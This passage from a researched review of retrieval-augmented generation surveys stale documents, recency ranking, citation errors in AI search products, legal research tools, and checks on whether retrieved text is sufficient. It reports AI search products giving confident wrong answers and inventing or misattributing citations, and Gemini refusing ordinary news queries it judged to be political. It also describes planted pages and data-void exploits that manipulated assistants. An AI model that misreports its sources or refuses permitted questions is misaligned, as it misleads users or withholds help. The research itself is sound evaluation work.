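When a model gave the old club despite the page, the page had still raised the new club's score, but by less than when the model updated its answer. It had also lowered the old club's score by much less. In gemma-4-31b, the old club's score fell by an average of 21.19 when the model updated its answer and by only 0.48 in the nine cases when it did not. In the other two models' failures, the new club was ahead in some of the later layers before the old club overtook it near the end.

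The researchers measured the scores but didn't alter any layer to see whether the answer would change, so this was not a causal test. The fact sheet also named the old club, so some of the support for that club may have come from the prompt rather than from training.

In a separate experiment, researchers repeated the full question after each page a model opened, so that the question was the last thing the model read. This corrected about a quarter (41 of 157) of the failed attempts to find the outdated line in a fact sheet.

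### When the model trusts a stale document

A model's tendency to follow documents becomes a problem when they are out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. For example, guidelines once recommended beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even if the heart was still pumping normally, but have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice.

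The researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. They then gave the model one outdated statement, labeled with its year. With that statement, Llama-3.1-8B got 30% of these medical questions wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B got 37% wrong. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their knowledge. A developer might well give that instruction to stop a model from inventing answers.

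Outdated documents also misled stronger models. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of those answers. The models were poor at judging which documents to use, though they could use them well. When six open models received the current document instead, each gave the current answer on at least 86 of 87 questions.

In those tests, the model had no current document to compare with the old one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models that had both. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and wrote questions about them. They gave one point for a correct answer, zero for an admission of uncertainty and minus one for a wrong answer, and reported the total as a percentage.

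Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.0 when given the current passage and six near-miss passages. When a single outdated passage replaced the near misses, its score fell to 73.0 and its share of wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 10.1%, even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of every passage and told the model to prefer the newest information. Models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only the outdated passage, and more often answered that they did not know when it found neither the current passage nor the outdated one.

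The outdated passages that Ouyang and colleagues used came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resembled the current ones. Old web pages differ more from new ones, which may make them easier to spot. Old versions of a company handbook are much more like the passages in the test.

### What dates and recency ranking can fix

Similarity search doesn't account for a document's age. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company changes a limit from 30 days to 60, both versions of the policy match a question about the limit almost equally well. A developer can add dates to the text that the model reads or to the formula that ranks the results.

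Dates in the text help less than one would expect. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 50 cases of guidance that was later reversed. They showed each model the old guidance twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The model should follow the guidance on the earlier date and reject it on the later one. Qwen2.5-72B made this switch in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved much less.

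A publication date shows when a document was written but not whether it still applies. A page from 1998 can be a good source for a date of birth. For the parental-leave question, the label "applies to people who joined before 1 July 2026" would be much more useful than "published 2024", but someone in HR has to write it.

Sorting the passages by date before giving them to the model can help or do serious harm. The table shows how models scored in Ouyang and colleagues' test when given one current and one outdated passage.

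| Order of the passages | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 73.0 | 50.9 | 33.9 |
| Newest first | 83.9 | 55.6 | 7.8 |
| Oldest first | 61.0 | 44.6 | 61.5 |

Putting the newest passage first helped both Llama models but sharply lowered Qwen's score, even though all the models received the same two passages. A developer would have to test the order again after changing models.

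Recency ranking acts earlier, when the system chooses which passages the model will see. A simple version combines similarity with a freshness score that halves over a fixed period, called the half-life:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Suppose the employee asks about parental leave in December 2026 and the half-life is 12 months. The weights and similarity scores here are invented.

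| Document | Similarity | Age | Freshness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 handbook | 0.90 | 35 months | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| July 2026 policy | 0.88 | 5 months | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Staff newsletter that mentions the policy | 0.80 | 1 week | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the old handbook first. Adding freshness moves the right document above the handbook but puts the newsletter, which contains no figures, at the top. A longer half-life or a smaller weight on freshness would correct this case but might bring back stale documents in others.

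Measurements show the same trade-off. When Ouyang and colleagues' search engine ignored document age, its top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. With a freshness formula, outdated documents appeared for 50% of questions, but current ones appeared for only 70%. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) reports a better result on a collection of security vulnerabilities. Its half-life formula put the newest item in the top ten 60% of the time, compared with 20% for sorting the most similar results by date, with a modest loss of precision.

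Stale documents can overturn correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues found that a ranking formula that accounted for dates reduced the share of correct answers overturned this way by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

On the open web, dates are often missing or misleading. When Cheng and Dou re-sorted the best chunks by the date each page was last changed, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 36.6%. When they instead added the date to the search query, it fell to 41.6%. They suggest that the search engine handled the longer queries badly, that many pages had no date, and that the date of a page's last change is a poor guide to when its facts were true. For example, a site can fix a typo on an old page and give the page today's date.

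False dates can also mislead language models that rank search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented dates to passages and had seven older models rerank them. One passage moved 95 places in a list of 100. But the researchers had given the oldest dates to the top passages, so any reshuffling near the top would have looked like a preference for newer ones. A second test, on pairs of equally relevant passages, is more convincing. Dating the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025 reversed the model's choice in up to 25% of pairs, on average.

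Telling a model to favor recent statements is not reliable either. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes that a model with this instruction can still choose the wrong value, and that sorting everything by date can make the results less relevant. It also warns that a system can give fewer stale answers just by declining to answer more often, which makes it less useful.

For a company's own documents, it is better to record which version replaced which. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* cites a system called VersionRAG, which keeps such a record and uses it to choose documents. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about document versions, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. With such a record, the assistant could exclude the 2024 handbook when answering a question about current leave and still use it for questions about the 2024 rules.

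## Missing sources in public and professional search products

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the documents, but in a public product the gaps arise on their own. A publisher may have blocked the crawler that collects web pages for the product, or nobody may have written a reliable page on the subject. Outsiders who test such products see the replies but usually not the full search results, so they can count wrong answers more easily than they can explain them.

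### Eight products and 200 excerpts

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight products: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each excerpt to every product and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

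Together, the products answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok-3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies, and never declined to answer.

Copilot was the only product that declined more often than it answered. According to the technology news site TechSpot, 16 of its 96 answers were completely right, 14 were partly right and 66 were completely wrong. If Copilot had been declining because it could distinguish good matches from bad ones, far more of its answers should have been right.

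The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok-3 answered more queries correctly than the free Perplexity and Grok-2, but they also answered more incorrectly, mainly because they gave definite answers when they could have declined.

Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The makers of five of the products disclose their crawlers' names, so the researchers knew which articles those products shouldn't have been able to read. They expected each product to answer correctly if its crawler had permission and to admit failure otherwise.

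Crawler permissions were a poor predictor of how well an assistant answered. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it was not allowed to access. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. No publisher blocked Copilot's crawler, yet Copilot declined to answer more often than any other assistant.

Blocking a crawler doesn't remove an article from the rest of the web. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although that publisher blocks its crawler. The researchers suspected that Perplexity had ignored the block, but they noted that a product can find information about an article on other pages that mention it. The test therefore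 can't show exactly what each product had in its context when it answered.

Some products invented web addresses. In 200 replies, Grok-3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and it sometimes named the right article but linked to a page that didn't exist. Readers who don't click such a link will take it as a sign that the search succeeded.

Gemini also declined some queries because the excerpt seemed to concern politics, even when the publisher allowed its crawler. It returned a message that it couldn't help with elections and political figures. These count as declined answers, but they don't show that Gemini had detected a lack of evidence.

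The researchers ran each query only once, though the same product can give different answers to the same query. They also asked the chatbots to trace quotations, which few people use them for. The Tow Center had found similar problems in a test of ChatGPT alone in November 2024. The companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so the error rates apply to products of that period.

### Chatbots that stopped declining

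Other tests used questions about the news. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU)'s *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. The most common problem, found in 31% of replies, was poor sourcing, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Sourcing was poor in 72% of Gemini's replies and in less than 25% of replies from each of the other three.

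According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of replies to questions about BBC news that had significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 study to 37% in the later study.

These percentages cover errors of every kind, so they don't measure what happens after a failed search. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC is closer to that subject, and the faults it lists include refusing a legitimate news question, making false statements about whether a source is available, and using an over-confident tone. A company can eliminate unnecessary refusals by making its assistant answer everything, but the assistant is then more likely to sound confident without evidence.

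NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted non-responses directly when it tested ten chatbots on ten false claims from the news. According to Euronews (2025), it asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in words that assumed the claim was true, and in words meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The first two rows below come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The other two follow from them, because NewsGuard counts every remaining reply as a debunk (a reply that corrects the claim).

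| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

From 2024 to 2025, the share of non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while the share of false answers rose by 17 points, nearly doubling, and the share of correct ones rose by 14. Someone who asked a chatbot about a false claim in 2025 was therefore more likely to get a correct answer than in 2024, but any answer they got was also more likely to be false.

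NewsGuard says chatbots stopped declining to answer because they began searching the web in real time. The timing fits, but the audit didn't compare the same model with and without search, and the companies made many other changes to their models that year. Search may also have encouraged answers simply because it nearly always returns some text.

NewsGuard's results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 11 chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, gave no answer 5% of the time, and corrected the claim 75% of the time. False claims and non-responses together made up 25% of replies, compared with 40% in June. Much of this variation probably comes from which false claims NewsGuard chose to test. The evidence that non-responses nearly disappeared is therefore stronger than the evidence that false answers doubled, since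 the non-response rate was already down to 5% in July.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of newer chatbots. NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare them with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The test was lenient, because a chatbot could pass without getting everything right, but it was equally lenient on search engines.

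### When one weak page is all there is

A blocked article still exists somewhere. For some searches, nobody has published anything reliable. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd called such a gap a data void: a search term for which little or no reliable material exists. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, summarise the five situations that Golebiewski and boyd described:

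- news is breaking and reporters haven't yet established the facts;
- a term is new;
- a term has gone out of use, but people still search for it;
- two terms for closely related things lead to separate bodies of material;
- a question is so loaded that reputable sources have never addressed it in those words.

After the November 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people searched for the town's name before officials had released much information. They found false claims about who was responsible.

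In a data void, one weak page can determine the answer because the search returns the closest match, however poor the source, and there are no competing pages. The model's parametric knowledge offers little protection, since a term that is rare on the web will also be rare in training data. The page directly answers the question, so it isn't a near miss, and it can count as sufficient context even though what it says is false.

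A fluent paragraph with citations also hides how little the search found, so the user loses a warning sign. Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. On an ordinary results page, the parent might notice a few obscure blogs and no medical sites.

Researchers created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The relevant page appeared in 31% of the test cases, nearly always with a citation. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the content they cited or used. Skeptical questions helped slightly, and the study found no large difference between the three models. The page's absence from the other 69% of cases doesn't mean the models rejected it, because some of the searches may never have found it.

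In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of products. They published articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion topic that was already widely discussed. They included distinctive details so that they could recognise the articles' content later, then questioned ten AI search products every day for a week.

| Topic | Products that cited the articles | Replies citing them | Replies repeating a distinctive detail |
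|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table start from the day each product first cited the articles. Over the whole week, for all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 replies cited the articles and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, points out that four of the products that cited the invented concept serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. The other four were Chinese.

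Existing writing on the opinion topic probably crowded out the new articles. The weak result for the invented product is harder to explain, because nobody had written about it before. Perhaps the search could draw on the many pages about real alternatives, since a person choosing a product wants to know how it compares with others. Liu and colleagues don't settle on one cause, because the topics differed in several ways. In a further experiment with ten invented topics, the number of search products that cited the articles ranged from none to eight.

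A citation also doesn't prove that a page shaped the answer. Once Perplexity had found the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 37.1% of its replies but never repeated a distinctive detail from them. Doubao, a Chinese assistant, repeated at least one such detail in 65.7% of its replies.

Before publishing anything, Liu and colleagues checked the ten products' answers about the invented concept and product. None of the answers contained a specific factual claim about either. The experiment needed topics for which this was true, so it can't show how often the products invent things in general. Still, the same products did much worse when there was one bad source to find, so for a question about something that doesn't exist, finding nothing may be safer than finding very little.

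The researchers deleted all the bad articles after 11 days, but several products continued to cite them during the remaining four days of the test. A product may keep an old copy of a page, so an assistant can cite a source that no longer exists.

In July 2026, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described coming across a data void by accident. While investigating a Texas businessman, they found a website for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company he had registered. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world. The reporters called the phone numbers, which were out of service, and could find no trace of the executives. They used the website's code and registration to trace it to a service that builds sites with AI for $2.99 a month.

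Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with its search results, nevertheless presented the company as genuine. When a reporter searched for an award that the site claimed to have won, the overview listed the company among its "recent notable recipients". The reporters could check these summaries against weeks of research, which an ordinary user would not have.

Google replied that for uncommon search terms "there might not be high quality information published that matches the query". That fairly describes a data void and explains why the overview had poor material, but not why Google showed a confident summary anyway.

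eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* describes a deliberate test. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a fake article calling himself a champion hot-dog eater, and AI tools were repeating the claim by the next day. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, although Google says it was already enforcing that rule. Such a policy can remove planted pages, but it can't supply the reliable page that a data void lacks. In the Brownsville case, the reporters never learned who had built the site or whether anyone was meant to believe it.

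### Claims that the cited pages don't contain

The reporters noticed the Brownsville error because they already knew a lot about the businessman. A more systematic method is to check every claim in a summary against its citations. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), researchers divided 7,491 overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited. They judged 88.97% of the claims consistent with those pages. The other 11.03%, or Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, puts it at one in nine, fell into three groups:

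- for 6.98% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim;
- for 2.66%, a cited page contradicted it;
- for 1.39%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

A claim that no cited page mentions may have come from the model's memory, which would be an undisclosed fallback, or from a database or a page that the product read but didn't cite. It is hard to tell which. For questions about the climate, for example, 48.23% of claims lacked support, largely because people had asked about the weather and Google had added temperatures and wind speeds from its own data feeds, and those figures may well have been correct.

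One in nine is therefore the share of claims that a reader couldn't confirm from the cited pages, not the share that were false. ProPublica mentions another analysis, reported by The New York Times in April 2026, that found the overviews accurate about nine times out of ten. Google said that analysis had "serious holes". The two results measure different things, despite their similar figures, because a cited page can fail to support an accurate claim or fully support a false one, as in the Brownsville case.

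Medical overviews did worse in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covers 3,474 of them. The researchers used a program called HallOumi to judge whether the cited text supported each statement, and it found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. Because the program was stricter than human reviewers, the researchers adjusted the figure to 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45.3% to 68.6%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all the statements in the overviews.

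The gap between 57% and 89% may overstate how much less reliable Google is on medicine, because the medical test was stricter. It compared a statement with the pages cited for that statement, while the general test accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview. A correct claim with a misplaced citation could fail the medical test and pass the general one. The stricter test is closer to what matters for a patient checking a particular piece of advice.

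### Legal research in a closed collection

A company that searches only its own collection can keep out fabricated web pages, such as those about invented businesses, but the collection may still lack an answer or contain outdated documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 legal questions to test three products that search professional legal material: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters.

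The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined or gave no valid support for its answer. The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Searching a curated collection helped, but the error rate was still too high for a lawyer to ignore.

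Lexis+ AI gave accurate and complete answers to 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete replies to more than 60%. It drew on articles by the company's own lawyers and could not directly search the general body of cases and statutes, so it often lacked the material to answer. Yet it hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, which answered far more questions. As with Copilot, a high rate of non-answers did not mean that the remaining answers were sound.

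Some of the errors came from outdated law. When asked about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from a 1992 case that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Legal databases can't just delete such cases, because lawyers need them for historical questions.

Other questions had no answer in any collection. The researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, so a search can return genuine passages about the case, but none that explain why she dissented. The tool accepted the false premise and added further false information about the case.

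## Judging whether the retrieved text is enough

A system could avoid errors like the one about Justice Ginsburg's dissent by checking, before it replies, whether the retrieved text contains an answer. The check has to work without access to the right answer. It also has to be accurate, because each mistake either lets a bad answer through or blocks a good one.

### What counts as enough

A retriever ranks each passage by its relevance, but whether the text is enough depends on all the passages together. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) takes this distinction from the law of evidence, where a single exhibit can be relevant but only the whole record can be sufficient for a finding. In its example, an assistant has to work out how long a camera part took to arrive. A note that the user ordered the part on 5 February is relevant, but it can't support the answer of five days unless the assistant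 also finds that the part arrived on 10 February.

Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, measured how often relevant text is not enough to answer a question. Their test has 192 questions, mostly on Mexican financial regulation, and their search kept only passages above a similarity cutoff. At least one passage passed the cutoff for 135 questions, but for 35 of those (26%) the passages lacked some or all of the facts needed for the answer. During development, they once raised the number of questions with a passage above the cutoff from 25 to 44 out of 50, but only one more question gained a passage with the answer.

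Joren and colleagues define sufficient context for the retrieved text as a whole. The text is sufficient if the information in it makes some answer to the question plausible. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

A text can be enough even if the reader has to combine facts from it, as long as the text supplies the link between them. The birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't show where Bob was born. The text would be enough if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ambiguity can also make a text insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would show that the city is in France.

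Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which Yoran and colleagues' filter checked for, because checking entailment requires a particular answer. A text that entails an answer is sufficient, but a sufficient text may not entail the answer in a test's answer key, for example because the key and the text are about two people with the same name.

### A model that labels the text

Joren and colleagues turned their definition into a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The prompt instructs the model to list the questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and to answer each one. The model then outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The prompt includes one worked example, a question about when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The example's text names the British Railways Board as the publisher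 and says it operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

To test this rater, human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts. Joren and colleagues made the pairs hard on purpose, for instance by including text that named the right person but didn't answer the question.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct when it labels a text sufficient | Share of sufficient texts it finds | Needs the correct answer |
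|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | No |
| Entailment model | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Search for the answer's exact words | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | Yes |

Gemini mislabelled 8 of the 115 cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. The entailment model was rarely wrong when it judged a text sufficient, but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient texts. It also needs the correct answer, which an assistant in use doesn't have.

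Automated raters for other kinds of text have made more mistakes. *SkillPager* (2026) used a model to judge whether excerpts from instruction documents contained the steps for a task, and it agreed with people in 82.3% of 96 cases. The model voted three times on each case, and agreement rose to 85.4% when the votes were unanimous. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) was stricter, wrongly accepting 6.4% of insufficient texts but rejecting 31.6% of sufficient ones. An assistant using it would seldom answer from inadequate text, but it would often decline or search again when it already had enough to answer.

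### What models do when the text falls short

In Joren and colleagues' tests, models often failed to detect that the retrieved text was insufficient, and giving them retrieved text made them decline to answer less often. This is a reason to use a separate rater.

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
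| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this fall is welcome, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. Gemini's 100% is also an odd baseline, since a model that declines every question isn't distinguishing between them. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, a smaller Google model, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. Questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average, so the text may not have caused the whole increase.

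Models did better on the 115 hand-labelled cases. When the text was insufficient, the five models tested declined 50% to 73% of the time and gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time.

Small and mid-sized open models also answer questions when the retrieved text is insufficient. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text. Qwen3-14B answered only 40.7% of them, but it also declined 27.0% of the questions it had enough text to answer. The larger Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient text and declined 11.7% of those with enough.

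### What a strict rule would cost

The simplest remedy is to decline whenever the rater labels the text insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against this, because the large models they tested answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They identified several reasons:

- The model already knew the answer from training, which they think explains most of the cases.
- The question had few possible answers. A model has an even chance with "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?"
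- The text supplied part of the answer and the model remembered the rest. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles.
- The question was ambiguous and the model guessed the intended meaning.
- The rater had mislabelled the text, or the model grading the answers had made a mistake.

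In their results for MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four facts, the rater labelled 55.4% of the texts insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 49.5% of the questions with insufficient text and 83.4% of the others. That comes to about 65 right answers per 100 questions, 27 of them on insufficient text. The strict rule of always declining when the text is insufficient would lose those 27 right answers to prevent at most 28 wrong ones.

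The strict rule loses far fewer correct answers when questions depend on the documents. On the hand-labelled cases with insufficient text, GPT-4o was right 23.1% of the time and the other four models less than 10%. A lucky right answer is also little help to a user who can't tell it from a wrong one. If the assistant answers correctly from memory but presents the answer as a search result, it is still using an undisclosed fallback.

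Newer models can answer more questions from memory, so declining whenever the retrieved text is insufficient loses more correct answers on public subjects. Hu and colleagues' search returned nothing for 56 questions, and 11 recent models answered between 33.9% and 89.3% of those correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 44.6 percentage points higher than the baseline, a 27-billion-parameter open model. When the text was sufficient, every model answered at least 95 of 98 questions correctly. AI agents, not people, judged which texts were sufficient, and each question had at most three passages. The models had probably been trained on many of these regulations, but they would not have been trained on a private company's leave policy.

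### Selective generation, step by step

Joren and colleagues' alternative, selective generation, treats the sufficiency label as one of two clues to whether an answer is right:

1. The model drafts an answer and rates its own confidence. For open models, the researchers sample 20 answers and repeatedly ask the model whether they are correct. That is expensive with commercial models, so they ask those for their two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and keep the likelier one.
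2. FLAMe, the smaller rater, reads the retrieved text in pieces of 1,600 tokens. If it labels any piece sufficient, the whole text counts as sufficient. This saves computing, but it could miss an answer that requires facts from two pieces.
3. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several clues into one probability, combines the confidence and the label.
4. The developer picks a threshold. The system gives the drafted answer if the probability that it is right reaches the threshold, and otherwise declines.

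The formula can be written as:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × label))

The label is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The researchers fit the numbers a, b and c on questions whose answers they know. A large c means the label matters a lot, and a c of zero means the system ignores it.

The threshold sets the balance between coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a system drafts answers to 100 questions and 64 of the drafts are right. (All these numbers are invented.)

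| Text | Model's confidence | Questions | Right drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | High | 35 | 32 |
| Sufficient | Low | 20 | 15 |
| Insufficient | High | 20 | 12 |
| Insufficient | Low | 25 | 5 |

Suppose the formula ranks the four groups in that order. Lowering the threshold then adds one group at a time.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective accuracy | Right drafts withheld |
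|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, high confidence | 35% | 32 | 3 | 91% | 32 |
| All sufficient | 55% | 47 | 8 | 85% | 17 |
| All sufficient, plus insufficient with high confidence | 75% | 59 | 16 | 79% | 5 |
| Everything | 100% | 64 | 36 | 64% | 0 |

Each step down the table gives users more right answers but also a larger share of wrong ones. The best row depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the third row is best, with 59 right and 16 wrong. If it does five times as much harm, as it might with drug doses, the first row is best.

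A system that used only confidence would answer the two high-confidence groups. Coverage would still be 55%, but only 80% of the answers would be right (44 of 55), compared with 85% when the system also uses the label.

Joren and colleagues' real gains were similar, with the label raising selective accuracy by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Gemma had the largest gain, over 10%, on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. Gemini gained over 5% on the same set when the system answered about 70% of the questions.

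For Gemma on MuSiQue, the sufficiency label added nothing to what the model's confidence already showed, and the regression set the label's weight, c, to zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so it failed on most questions even with sufficient text. A sufficiency check therefore helps only a model that can use good text.

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) uses a similar regression but checks the drafted answer itself against the passages. It labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, taking into account how much the passages disagree. At 30% coverage, it cut the share of answers without proper support from 25.9% to 16.4%. It worked much less well outside the kind of data built for it. On a separate test of spotting made-up answers, it scored 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

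### Corrective RAG

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use the check to decide what text the model should receive. Their evaluator is a small language model with 0.77 billion parameters. It reads the question with one document at a time, usually ten in all, and gives each document a relevance score from −1 to 1. Two thresholds turn the scores into one of three actions:

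- **Correct.** At least one document scores above the upper threshold. The system splits the documents into strips of a few sentences, discards the strips with low scores, and gives the rest to the model.
- **Incorrect.** Every document scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all, rewrites the question as keywords, and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous.** Anything in between. The system combines the trimmed documents with web results.

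For PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded all the documents only when the evaluator gave every one nearly the lowest possible score. Accuracy on PopQA rose from 50.5% to 54.9% with ordinary Llama 2, and from 52.8% to 59.8% with a version of Llama 2 trained for Self-RAG, described below.

The three-way choice accounted for little of the gain, much of which came from removing irrelevant sentences. When Yan and colleagues removed one action at a time, accuracy with ordinary Llama 2 fell by 0.5 to 1.7 points. When they stopped trimming the documents, it fell by 5.1 points, to slightly below ordinary retrieval.

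The evaluator judged the retrieved documents correctly 84.3% of the time on PopQA, compared with at most 64.7% for ChatGPT. But its positive training examples were passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, so a passage could count as good without containing the answer.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) used the original evaluator with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and examined which words most affected the evaluator's scores in nine examples. The scores depended mostly on whether the names in the question and document matched. The evaluator gave a low score to a document that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?", apparently because film titles were rare in its training data.

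| Action | Share of PopQA questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous, without a web search | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

The evaluator separated good retrievals from bad ones overall, but it could be confidently wrong. For 40 questions about people's religion, its most common label for the documents was "Correct", yet the system answered only 5% of them correctly. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were about the right person but didn't give the religion. On a set of science questions, which rarely name anyone, the evaluator labelled the documents "Ambiguous" 88.3% of the time.

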